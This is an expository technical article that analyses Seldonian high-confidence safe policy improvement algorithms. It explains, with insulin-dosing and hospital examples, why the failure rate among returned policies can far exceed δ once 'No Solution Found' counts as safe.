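# How often a policy returned by a high-confidence safety algorithm is unsafe

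## What the algorithm guarantees, and how "No Solution Found" is counted

High-confidence policy improvement is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. It uses records of past decisions to learn a better decision rule while limiting the risk that the new rule is worse than a standard the user sets. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presented one such algorithm. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented a more general framework, which covers any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure and also applies to regression and classification. Thomas and his colleagues call algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

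The user of a high-confidence safety algorithm chooses a number δ (delta), often 0.05, that limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. The algorithm can also return No Solution Found (NSF) instead of a policy, which counts as safe. The limit therefore applies to all runs, including those that end in NSF. Among the policies returned, the share that are unsafe can be much larger than δ.

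### An example: insulin doses

A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal to avoid high blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which can lead to confusion, coma and death. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on this problem using a detailed simulator of human metabolism.

A policy is a rule that specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Here it determines how much insulin the person injects before eating. The baseline policy is the one already in use, such as a physician's dosing rule, and it stays in place if the algorithm returns no policy. The data are records of days when the person followed the baseline policy.

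Reinforcement learning scores each record with rewards, and the total reward is the record's "return". "Performance" here means a policy's expected return, to avoid confusion with an algorithm "returning" a policy. In the insulin example, performance is higher the closer blood sugar stays to its best level.

Safety is a separate matter, and a constraint function g measures it. A policy is unsafe exactly when its true g is above zero. For insulin, g compares the new policy with the baseline:

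g(new policy) = (expected safety score under the baseline) − (expected safety score under the new policy)

Suppose that a day with hypoglycemia scores −1 and any other day scores 0. If the baseline leads to hypoglycemia on 10% of days and a new policy on 12%, then g = −0.10 − (−0.12) = 0.02, and the new policy is unsafe. A policy with hypoglycemia on 7% of days has g = −0.03 and is safe. Nobody knows these true percentages, so the algorithm has to estimate them from a limited number of recorded days, all of which come from the baseline.

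### The steps of the 2015 algorithm

The algorithm of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh deals with one kind of undesirable behaviour, low performance. The user sets a threshold, ρ₋, and a policy is unsafe if its true performance, ρ, is below it, so the constraint function is g = ρ₋ − ρ. In their experiments, the threshold was an estimate of the baseline's performance, and δ was 0.05. A run is one application of the algorithm to one data set.

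1. Split the records into a training set, with one fifth of them, and a test set, with the other four fifths.
2. Use the training set to pick a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a 1 − δ lower bound on the candidate's performance, that is, a bound from a procedure that overshoots the true value with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, return the candidate. Otherwise return NSF.

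In step 2, the algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give for each policy it evaluates. If the predicted bound clears the threshold, the policy's score is its estimated performance; otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate. With few records, this search tends to overfit, choosing a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. One version of the algorithm therefore keeps the candidate close to the baseline by mixing the two policies. In a half-and-half mixture, an action with probability 0.4 under the baseline must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

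Step 3 uses importance sampling to estimate from the old records how the candidate policy, which nobody has used, would perform. If the candidate would choose a certain dose with probability 0.4 and the baseline chose it with probability 0.2, a record with that dose gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios. The average of the weighted returns is the estimate.

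The lower bound lies some way below that average. With Student's t-test, one of three methods in the 2015 paper, it is

lower bound = average − t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test records and t is a constant that depends on δ and m. Suppose there are 500 records, so that m = 400, with δ = 0.05, a threshold of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then t is about 1.65 and the margin is 1.65 × 0.5/20, or about 0.041. A candidate with an average of 0.66 has a lower bound of 0.619, and the algorithm returns it. A candidate with an average of 0.63 has a lower bound of 0.589, and the output is NSF, although the estimate itself is above the threshold.

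The t-test and the bootstrap (which resamples the data) rely on approximations, so their true error probability can exceed δ. The third method, a concentration inequality, avoids these approximations but needs more data. All three assume that the process that produced the records will stay the same.

### Why the algorithm tests only one candidate

The algorithm sets aside most of the data for a single test because each extra test adds another chance that an unsafe policy passes by mistake. This is the multiple-comparisons problem. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tests two policies on all the data and returns one that passes. If both are unsafe, each can pass by mistake with probability δ, so the algorithm can return an unsafe policy with probability up to 2δ. With 20 unsafe policies and δ = 0.05, this upper bound reaches 100%. Even if the 20 tests erred independently,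 the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 64%.

Testing only the best of many policies is still unreliable if the search used the same data, because the search favours policies that happen to look better on those data than they are. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) compares this to forming a hypothesis from a set of data and then testing it on the same set. He tried the approach in preliminary experiments, and its error rates were significantly too large. Statistical corrections for multiple tests exist, but they require more data for each test, and only one test is needed here.

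When the test data are separate from the training data, the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. Any given training set yields one candidate policy, chosen without using the test set. The algorithm can return an unsafe policy only if this candidate is unsafe and passes the test. An unsafe candidate's true performance is below the threshold, so it passes only if the lower bound exceeds its true performance, which happens with probability at most δ. Since this limit holds for every training set, it holds overall.

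UMass Amherst's online tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* points out that the guarantee holds however the algorithm computes its candidate, as long as it does not use the test data to do so. An algorithm whose candidates are nearly all unsafe therefore has the same guarantee as one whose candidates are nearly all safe.

### The Seldonian constraint

The 2019 framework states the guarantee in one line:

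Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the algorithm's output on D. The inequality means that the probability that the output has a g of zero or less is at least 1 − δ. If there are several constraint functions, each has its own δ and inequality.

Only the data set is random in this statement. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, UMass Amherst counts them as part of D.) The probability therefore describes what would happen over many data sets drawn in the same way, such as many separate sets of 500 recorded days from the same patient. It does not describe a particular policy. Thomas and colleagues stress in their supplement that any given policy is either safe or not, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which.

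The probability in the constraint is also different from the chance of harm when someone uses a policy. A dosing policy that leads to hypoglycemia on 9% of days is safe if the baseline does so on 10%, but the patient still faces a 9% chance of hypoglycemia each day, whatever the value of δ. The supplement has a similar example, a program that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user could define the program as safe if it calls a malignant tumour benign with probability at most 0.1%. Setting δ = 0.05 would then allow the algorithm to return a program that exceeds this 0.1% limit for up to 5% of training data sets.

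### Three outcomes and two failure rates

A run can end in one of three ways.

| Outcome of the run | Value of g | Meets the constraint? | Is there a new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | zero or below | yes | yes |
| Unsafe policy | above zero | no | yes |
| No Solution Found | zero or below, by convention | yes | no |

Write s, u and n for the probabilities of a safe policy, an unsafe policy and NSF, so that s + u + n = 1. Three quantities follow from them:

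- The failure rate per run is u, the probability that a run returns an unsafe policy, out of all runs.
- The return probability is s + u, the probability that a run returns a policy at all.
- The failure rate among returned policies is u / (s + u), the probability that a policy is unsafe, given that a run returned it.

The Seldonian constraint requires s + n to be at least 1 − δ, or equivalently, u to be at most δ. It limits the failure rate per run but sets no minimum for s.

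Suppose a hospital applies the algorithm to 1,000 data sets with δ = 0.05, and 900 runs return No Solution Found, 60 return a safe policy and 40 return an unsafe one. The failure rate per run is 40/1,000, or 4%, which is within the 5% that the guarantee allows. The failure rate among returned policies is 40/100, or 40%. The guarantee also bounds this second rate, at δ divided by the probability that a run returns a policy, but here that bound is 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

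### Why No Solution Found counts as safe

The constraint applies to every output, so NSF needs a value of g. In section 3.4 of the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues include NSF in the set of possible solutions and set g(NSF) ≤ 0. Without such a rule, there might be no Seldonian algorithm for a small data set, because no method could find a policy with enough confidence that it is safe. They write that the rule suits problems in which returning no policy is not itself harmful, usually because an existing policy can stay in use, but that the framework may not be usable when a new decision has to be made.

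Counting NSF as safe fits the insulin case well, because the patient stays on the baseline policy, and g, which compares a policy with the baseline, is exactly zero for the baseline itself. The convention fits less well when g measures behaviour against a fixed standard. If the user of the 2015 algorithm sets the threshold above the baseline's performance, a run that ends in NSF counts as safe even though it leaves a substandard policy in place.

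An algorithm that always returns NSF therefore satisfies the constraint for any δ. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm trivially Seldonian, and they leave it to the designer's objective, rather than the guarantee, to favour algorithms that return NSF less often.

An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), has the opposite sign, g(NSF) > 0, in section 5.6. A few lines later, it states that the algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian, but if g(NSF) were above zero, that algorithm would break the constraint on every run. The inequality is almost certainly a slip, since everything around it makes sense only with g(NSF) ≤ 0.

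If g(NSF) were above zero instead, the constraint would require s, the probability of returning a safe policy, to be at least 1 − δ. Unsafe policies and NSF together would then make up at most δ of all runs, so the failure rate among returned policies could not exceed δ either. No algorithm could meet this constraint when there is too little data or no safe policy exists, although many readers may think it is the guarantee they have.

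### How the sources word the guarantee

Thomas explains in his dissertation that, with confidence 1 − δ, a safe algorithm will return either NSF or a policy that meets the threshold. He writes that it is "not correct" to say with confidence 1 − δ that a policy the algorithm has returned meets the threshold. His counterexample is an algorithm that, whatever the data, returns NSF with probability 1 − δ and some policy otherwise. It returns a policy with probability δ, so it returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. If the user sets a threshold that no policy can meet, every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe, but the algorithm still satisfies its guarantee.

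Thomas also renamed the algorithm for this reason. The name "high confidence policy improvement" wrongly implied that the method would improve the policy with high confidence, so his dissertation calls it "safe policy improvement". An older method, conservative policy iteration, is guaranteed to improve the policy with high probability if the current policy is far enough from the best one, but Thomas found that it needs impractically large amounts of data.

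Other passages are easier to misread. Thomas and colleagues open the 2015 abstract with guarantees about "each policy that it proposes", though the next sentence gives the exact version, in which δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the threshold. In the same paper, they call a policy safe if the data support, with confidence 1 − δ, the claim that it meets the threshold. As they note, this makes "a policy is safe" a statement about belief given the data, not about the policy itself. In the 2019 usage, safety is a fixed property of the policy. u is made up of the policies that are safe in the 2015 sense, because they passed the test, but unsafe in the 2019 sense, because their true g is above zero.

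In section 3.3 of the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues explain the constraint by imagining many training data sets and expecting at most roughly 100δ% of "the resulting solutions (models)" to produce undesirable behaviour. This is true only if NSF counts as a solution. In the hospital example, 4% of the 1,000 outputs are unsafe, which fits the claim, but 40% of the 100 actual models are unsafe. The supplement doesn't introduce NSF until the next section, so a reader of this passage has no reason to include it. The main text is more precise. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm will not output a policy that increases the undesirable behaviour. A run that ends in NSF meets this condition because it outputs no policy, so NSF doesn't need to be counted as a solution.

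The tutorials can mislead in the same way. UMass Amherst describes a Seldonian algorithm as one that returns, "with high probability, a solution" that breaks none of the constraints, which sounds like a promise to return something useful. Its tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* makes a stronger claim, that if the test's upper bound on g is zero or less, then the candidate's g is zero or less with high probability. But 1 − δ applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, not to a candidate that has already passed the test. The probability that such a candidate is safe also depends on how many of the candidates are unsafe to begin with.

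*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. It calls Seldonian bounds "conditional, high-probability" and its own "marginal, expected value". The contrast with "marginal" suggests that "conditional" here means conditional on the data set. The word could be misread as saying that the guarantee holds given that the algorithm returned a policy, which Thomas's counterexample rules out. A Seldonian guarantee requires the resulting policy to be acceptable for at least a share 1 − δ of data sets, while a marginal guarantee limits the expected loss averaged over data sets. Suppose a method produces a policy with an expected loss of 0 for 90% of data sets and 0.5 for the other 10%. The average is 0.05, so the method meets a marginal limit of 0.05. It fails a Seldonian constraint with the same limit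 and δ = 0.05, because 10% of data sets lead to a policy above the limit.

Prinster and colleagues state the Seldonian guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the deployed policy satisfies the constraints. This is correct if "deployed" includes the baseline policy that stays in use after NSF, and if the baseline also satisfies the constraints. Later in the same paragraph, they say that Seldonian algorithms can certify, with high probability, that a returned solution meets the user's constraints. This guarantee alone does not support that claim for a solution other than NSF.

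## How far the failure rate among returned policies can exceed δ

### The bound

Write r for the return probability, s + u. The failure rate among returned policies is then u / r. Every run that returns an unsafe policy is also a run that returns a policy, so restricting attention to the runs that return something removes none of the failures. It only removes the NSF runs from the denominator. Since the guarantee keeps u at or below δ, and no share can exceed 1,

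failure rate among returned policies = u / r ≤ min(1, δ / r)

If r is zero, there are no returned policies and the rate is undefined. For δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

| Return probability | Highest possible failure rate among returned policies | Expected numbers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 unsafe out of 1,000 returned |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50 unsafe out of 500 returned |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50 unsafe out of 100 returned |
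| 0.05 | 100% | 50 unsafe out of 50 returned |

When the return probability r is below 0.05, the bound stays at 100%. Someone who knows only δ and r can be sure that at most a share q of returned policies is unsafe only if r is at least δ/q. For q = 10% and δ = 0.05, at least half of all runs must return a policy.

Published experiments come close to both ends of this table. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained language models to be helpful, subject to a Seldonian limit on harmful responses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe. If the return probability there is 1, the failure rate among returned policies equals the failure rate among all runs, which is at most 10%. At the other end, Thomas and colleagues ran their 2015 algorithm on Mountain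 Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With 50 records and the concentration inequality, none of the 100 trials changed the policy. If another trial had returned a new policy, δ would have put almost no limit on the probability that it was unsafe.

r depends on how much data there is, how noisy it is, how good the candidate search is and whether any safe policy exists; the user does not set it. The same algorithm with the same δ can belong in the top row for one problem and the bottom row for another.

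Chittepu and colleagues correctly bound u, but in the last lines of their proof they also conclude that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not follow, because the theorem still holds when every candidate is unsafe and that probability is 0.

### Algorithms that reach the bound

Thomas's counterexample is an algorithm that ignores its data and returns a policy with probability δ. If that policy is unsafe, u and r both equal δ, so the algorithm reaches the bottom row.

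If a safe policy also exists, the bounds in the other rows can also be reached. For example, an algorithm that returns the unsafe policy with probability 0.05, the safe one with probability 0.45 and NSF otherwise has a return probability of 0.5 and a failure rate among returned policies of exactly 10%. So no tighter bound follows from δ and r alone.

Even a sensible algorithm behaves this way when no available policy is safe, for example when the user of the 2015 algorithm sets a threshold that no policy can reach.

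In the earlier example, with 400 test records, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.60, a candidate passes if its average is at least about 0.641. We assume that the average follows a normal distribution.

| True performance of the candidate | Return probability | Failure rate per run | Failure rate among returned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 0.60 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 100% |
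| 0.55 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |

The failure rate per run falls to a small fraction of δ, while the failure rate among returned policies stays the same. More data do not lower the rate among returned policies either. With 4,000 test records, a candidate with a true performance of 0.58 passes less than once in 50,000 runs, but it is still unsafe whenever it passes.

### A baseline that nothing can beat

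This can happen even with a reasonable threshold. If a policy must perform at least as well as the baseline to count as safe, as in the insulin example, and the baseline is strictly better than every other policy the algorithm can choose, then every new policy it returns is unsafe.

This cannot happen in a fully observed Markov decision process if the baseline is stochastic, meaning that it chooses among actions at random. The baseline usually has to be stochastic, because importance sampling can only evaluate a new policy if the records contain the actions that it would take. In a fully observed process, the policy sees the current state, which contains everything that affects what happens next. The baseline's expected return from a state is then an average over its actions, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one action must do as well as the average. A policy that takes such an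 action in every state performs at least as well as the baseline. This policy is different from the baseline, so the baseline cannot be strictly better than all others.

The argument fails if the algorithm isn't allowed to choose that policy. Suppose that treatment A works for 80% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The baseline gives A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, so it works for 74% of patients. Giving everyone A would be better. But if A is scarce and the algorithm can only consider policies that give it with probability 0.7 or less, the baseline is strictly the best of them.

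It also fails if the policy cannot see the whole state. Suppose a patient comes for two visits and needs drug A at one and drug B at the other, in either order, but the policy does not see which drug the patient got first. If it gives A with probability p at each visit, the treatment works with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero if the policy always gives A, 50% at p = 0.5, and below 50% for every other p, so a baseline that tosses a fair coin is strictly better than all other policies of this kind. Thomas and colleagues' 2015 algorithm covers such cases because it allows policies that depend on observations instead of states.

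### Why no algorithm can limit this rate in every environment

Under weak assumptions, the only algorithm that directly limits the failure rate among returned policies is one that never returns a policy.

An environment, here, is a full description of how the world responds to actions. It determines how likely each data set is and what the true g of each policy is. The user does not know which environment is the real one. Assume two things about the environments that the algorithm has to handle:

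- Any data set that is possible in one environment is possible in all of them.
- In at least one environment, every policy is unsafe. Call it the barren environment.

Then an algorithm that keeps its failure rate among returned policies below 100% in every environment must always return NSF.

To see why, suppose that the algorithm returns a policy for some data set that can occur in one of the environments. By the first assumption, the same data set can occur in the barren environment, so the algorithm sometimes returns a policy there too. Every policy it returns there is unsafe, which makes its failure rate among returned policies 100%. The only way to avoid this is to return NSF for every possible data set. (With continuous measurements, any single data set has probability zero, and the argument applies to collections of data sets with positive probability instead.)

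The proof holds for any amount of data and any statistical test, and it rules out a limit of 99% as well as one of 5%. An algorithm can meet a limit on the failure rate per run by rarely returning a policy in the barren environment, which makes u small. This doesn't lower the ratio u / r, which is 1 there because u and r are equal. Benjamini and Hochberg made a similar argument about statistical tests in 1995.

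The first assumption is often realistic. If hypoglycemia is possible but not certain each day, whatever the dose, then any sequence of days with and without it can occur in any environment.

When the performance threshold is fixed, any safe algorithm that sometimes returns a policy will, in some environment, return only unsafe ones. Thomas and colleagues require a safe algorithm to assume only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy may see only part of the state. If the algorithm sometimes returns a policy in one such environment, we can construct another in which each record comes from the first environment with probability 1% and otherwise has the lowest possible return, whatever the policy does. If returns range from 0 to 1, no policy in the new environment can perform better than 0.01, so all are unsafe when the threshold is 0.60. But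 there is a tiny chance that every record in the data set comes from the first environment, so the algorithm still sometimes returns a policy, which must be unsafe.

If the standard is a stochastic baseline, the process is fully observed and the class of policies is unrestricted, there is no barren environment, as explained in the previous section. Even so, an algorithm that ever returns a new policy cannot keep its failure rate among returned policies below, say, 40% in every environment. Suppose that there are two doses, A and B, and that the baseline picks each half of the time. Any other policy favours A or B. If the doses are equally good, all policies are safe. If A is very slightly better, policies that favour B are unsafe, but the data look almost the same, so the algorithm returns almost the same mix of policies. If B is very slightly better, the policies that favour A are unsafe.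 The shares of returned policies that favour A and B add up to 100%, so the failure rate is about 50% or more in at least one of these last two cases.

This second result is less worrying than the first because its unsafe policies are barely worse than the baseline. In a barren environment, unsafe policies can be much worse.

### Assumptions that make a limit possible

An algorithm can escape the impossibility result if its user knows something that rules out the barren environment or makes it unlikely.

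If the user knows a policy that is safe in every environment, the algorithm can return it instead of NSF. The return probability is then 1, so the failure rate among returned policies is at most δ. The method of Prinster and colleagues also depends on having such a policy. It limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe policy to take any action, so a very low limit produces a policy close to the safe one.

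If the user knows a minimum for the probability that the algorithm returns a policy, the failure rate among returned policies is at most δ divided by that minimum. With δ = 0.05 and a minimum of 0.5, the limit is 10%. A minimum above δ also rules out the barren environment, where a Seldonian algorithm returns a policy with probability at most δ. The guarantee doesn't include a minimum, so the user has to get it from another source.

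The user may also have a prior, that is, a probability for each environment. Suppose that a barren environment, where 5% of runs return a policy, has a prior probability of 10%. The alternative, with a probability of 90%, is an environment where 80% of runs return a policy and 1% of runs return an unsafe one. Averaged over both, the failure rate among returned policies is

(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80) = 0.014 / 0.725, or about 1.9%

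Swapping the prior probabilities gives 0.046 / 0.125, or about 37%, with the same algorithm and δ. These averages do not contradict the impossibility result, because the failure rate in the barren environment is still 100%. A similar calculation uses a prior over candidates and the power of the test.

Finally, the first assumption fails if some data sets are impossible in the barren environment. An algorithm that returned a policy only for those data sets would never return one there. Such data sets rarely exist when the records are noisy.

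### Algorithms that always return a policy

Some algorithms have no NSF output and always return a policy, so the failure rate among returned policies equals the overall failure rate, and δ limits both. This does not necessarily solve the problem, because many of these algorithms return the baseline, or something close to it, when the data are insufficient.

One example is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and Trichelair (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced. Its policy-based version works as follows:

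1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the data.
2. If an action occurs fewer than a set number of times in a state, keep the baseline's probability for that action there.
3. Estimate from the data how the environment behaves, and use this estimate to find the best policy that respects step 2.

Suppose the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in some state, and the first and last are rare in the data. SPIBB keeps those two at 0.1 and 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the other two looks better. If all actions are rare in all states, SPIBB returns the baseline.

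Laroche and Trichelair prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the baseline − 4εV/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the allowed error in the estimated environment, V is an upper limit on the size of the return, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The last term is a slack. The theorem limits the failure rate to δ if "unsafe" means worse than the baseline by more than the slack. It sets no limit on how often the policy is worse by a smaller amount, which could happen in every run. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about safe policy improvement in general, noting that the slack means improvement is "not necessarily achieved".

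The slack can be large. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a slack of a tenth of V requires ε = 0.00125. Under the formula for the minimum count in step 2, an action must then occur about 17 million times in a state before SPIBB may change the action's probability there. Users typically set the minimum count by hand instead.

Even without any slack, the original question comes back for the policies that differ from the baseline. Write c for the probability that the algorithm returns such a policy. If g compares policies with the baseline, the baseline is safe, so every unsafe policy is one that differs from it. By the same reasoning as before,

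failure rate among policies that differ from the baseline = u / c ≤ min(1, δ / c)

The earlier table therefore applies with c in place of r. An algorithm that returns the baseline in 95% of runs and a worse policy in the other 5% has a failure rate among returned policies of only 5%, even though every change it makes is for the worse. Returning the baseline instead of NSF relabels the outcome without changing the patient's treatment.

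The method in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) has the same structure. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses and a scoring rule picks one. The method chooses an N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise keeps the existing policy, N = 1. Its "no-harm guarantee", which holds as the sample grows large, covers both outcomes together. It therefore doesn't give the failure rate among choices above 1, which is the rate someone needs after seeing the method choose N = 8.

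Calculating the failure rate among changed policies requires knowing how often the algorithm changes the policy as well as how often it fails. For their 2019 insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues plot both the probability of returning a policy that increases low blood sugar (u) and the probability of returning one that differs from the initial policy (c). The failure rate among changed policies is u / c. Thomas and colleagues note in the 2017 version that the comparison algorithm, which had no safety test, always changed the policy. Its c was therefore 1, and its failure rate among changed policies was the same as its overall failure rate.

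*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also reports both the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline (the "mistake rate") and the probability of returning a better one (the "improvement rate"). Its algorithm learns policies that choose between two treatments but can abstain when the evidence for a patient is unclear, in which case the patient gets the baseline treatment. It tests several of these policies, with a correction for multiple tests, and returns the first that passes. In simulations with δ = 0.05, the mistake rate stayed at or below 5%. If the mistake rate were 2% and the improvement rate 6%, a quarter of the returned policies would be worse than the baseline, ignoring any that were equally good.

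Sawarni and colleagues also vary the gap between the baseline and the best possible policy. As the gap shrinks to zero, the improvement rate must also fall to zero, because no better policy is left to find. When the gap is zero, any returned policy that does not tie with the baseline is worse than it, even if the mistake rate is far below δ.

The failure rate among new policies also depends on what counts as new. A policy that treats 2% of patients differently from the baseline is new, and so is one that treats all of them differently. An algorithm could replace every NSF with a copy of the baseline that differs only in a situation that never occurs. This copy would be safe and technically new, so c would be 1 and at most 5% of the new policies would be unsafe. A useful failure rate requires deciding beforehand how large a difference makes a policy new, and leaving smaller changes out of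 both u and c.

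## Calculating the rate from candidate quality and test power

The bound δ/r is a worst case. Someone who knows or assumes how good the candidates are and how often they pass the safety test can directly calculate the failure rate among returned policies.

### The formula

The calculation needs three probabilities:

- b, the probability that a run's candidate is unsafe
- α, the probability that an unsafe candidate passes the safety test, which is at most δ
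- β, the power of the test, which is the probability that a safe candidate passes

A run returns an unsafe policy when its candidate is unsafe and passes, so u = bα. It returns a safe policy when its candidate is safe and passes, so s = (1 − b)β. All other runs end in NSF. Putting these values into u / (s + u) gives

failure rate among returned policies = bα / (bα + (1 − b)β)

Some unsafe candidates pass more easily than others, so α is an average over the unsafe candidates, weighted by how often the search produces each one. β is the same kind of average over the safe candidates.

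Since α is at most δ, the failure rate per run is at most bδ. If a fifth of the candidates are unsafe (b = 0.2) and δ = 0.05, at most 1% of runs return an unsafe policy. The guarantee alone limits this rate to 5%, whatever the quality of the candidates.

The formula is easier to read as odds:

unsafe : safe among returned policies = (b / (1 − b)) × (α / β)

The first factor is the odds that a candidate is unsafe before the test, and the test multiplies these odds by α/β. Suppose half of the candidates are unsafe and α is 5%. With a power β of 80%, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:16, and 6% of returned policies are unsafe. With the same δ but a power of 10%, the odds fall only to 1:2, and a third of returned policies are unsafe.

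If α equals δ, the failure rate among returned policies exceeds δ when bδ > δ(bδ + (1 − b)β). Dividing by δ and rearranging turns this into

b(1 − δ) > (1 − b)β

For δ = 0.05, the condition gives these limits:

| Power | Largest share of unsafe candidates that keeps the rate at or below 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 26% | 21% |
| 64% | 40% |
| 91% | 49% |
| 100% | 51% |

When more than 51% of candidates are unsafe, even perfect power cannot bring the rate down to 5% unless α is below δ.

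If safe candidates pass at least as often as unsafe ones, α/β is at most 1, so the failure rate among returned policies is at most b. The test lowers the rate below b only if safe candidates pass more often. In Thomas's counterexample, safe and unsafe candidates pass equally often, so the rate equals b.

### A normal model of the safety test

A candidate's chance of passing depends mainly on how far its true performance is above or below the threshold, relative to the noise in the estimate. The candidate's safety margin is its true performance minus the threshold, so it is negative for unsafe candidates. For other constraint functions, the safety margin is −g. The noise is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √m.

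Assume again that the estimate is normally distributed around the true performance. With δ = 0.05, a candidate passes if its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. A candidate with a safety margin of two standard errors therefore needs an estimate no more than 0.355 standard errors below its true performance. In general,

probability of passing = Φ(safety margin / standard error − 1.645)

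where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The middle column of the next table uses the earlier example with 400 test records, where the threshold is 0.60 and the standard error is 0.025.

| Safety margin in standard errors | True performance in the example | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.575 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.600 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.625 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.650 | 64% |
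| 3 | 0.675 | 91% |

For the test to have 80% power, a policy needs a safety margin of about 2.5 standard errors, or a true performance of 0.662. Many policies that are safe and better than the baseline will fail such a test most of the time.

Sawarni and colleagues use a test of the same form. In their simulations the algorithm can test up to five candidates, so it corrects for multiple tests by subtracting 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. A candidate with a safety margin of one standard error then passes its test 9% of the time, and a candidate with a margin of two standard errors passes 37% of the time.

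### A thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the algorithm once on their own records, with δ = 0.05. At 900 of them the candidate is just on the unsafe side of the threshold, and at the other 100 it is safe by one standard error. About 5% of the unsafe candidates (45) and about 26% of the safe ones (26) pass. The other 929 hospitals get NSF.

The guarantee holds because only 4.5% of runs return an unsafe policy. But 45 of the 71 returned policies, or 63%, are unsafe. The table shows the same calculation for better sets of candidates, with the bound δ/r for comparison.

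| Unsafe candidates | Unsafe policies returned | Safe policies returned | Failure rate per run | Failure rate among returned policies | Bound δ/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (b = 0.9) | 45 | 26 | 4.5% | 63% | 70% |
| 500 (b = 0.5) | 25 | 130 | 2.5% | 16% | 32% |
| 100 (b = 0.1) | 5 | 234 | 0.5% | 2% | 21% |

All three rows use the same algorithm, test and δ, and differ only in their candidates. The failure rate among returned policies still ranges from 2% to 63%. When α equals δ, as it does here, this rate is exactly b times the bound, so the bound is close to the actual rate only when nearly all candidates are unsafe.

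### Why a search can produce many unsafe candidates

A value of b near 0.9 is plausible even for an algorithm that looks for candidates likely to pass, because the search has to predict the test's result from much less data than the test uses. In the example, 100 training records give a standard error of 0.05, twice that of the test. A policy just below the threshold needs a training average of 0.641 to look as if it will pass, and it reaches this by luck 21% of the time.

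Another UMass Amherst tutorial, *Advanced Topics*, describes the common precaution of doubling the width of the test's confidence interval when predicting the result. It calls this a hack and lists a more principled prediction method as an open problem. In the example, doubling raises the required training average to 0.682 and cuts the borderline policy's chance of reaching it to 5%. But if a search evaluates 50 borderline policies with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches it is still 92%. The chance is lower in real searches, which evaluate similar policies whose errors are correlated.

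Whether this happens depends on the other policies available. If many are clearly safe, they will usually have the best training averages, so b will be small. If the baseline is already close to the best policy, most apparent improvement is luck.

Simulations by Sawarni and colleagues show how much the choice of candidates matters. One of their comparison algorithms picks the policy with the best estimated value and runs the same test against the baseline, but only once. With 500 records or fewer, this algorithm did better than the alternatives. With 1,000 or more, their own algorithm had the highest improvement rate, even though each of its tests is stricter. Its advantage must come from its candidates, which can abstain, and from having up to five of them.

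### How bad the returned failures are

The 1,000-hospital example puts all 900 unsafe candidates just below the threshold, where unsafe candidates pass most often. Suppose instead that 300 are just below the threshold, 300 are one standard error below it and 300 are two standard errors below it. The first group contributes 15 returned policies, the second about 1 and the third almost none. The failure rate among returned policies falls from 63% to 38%, and nearly all the unsafe policies still returned are just below the threshold.

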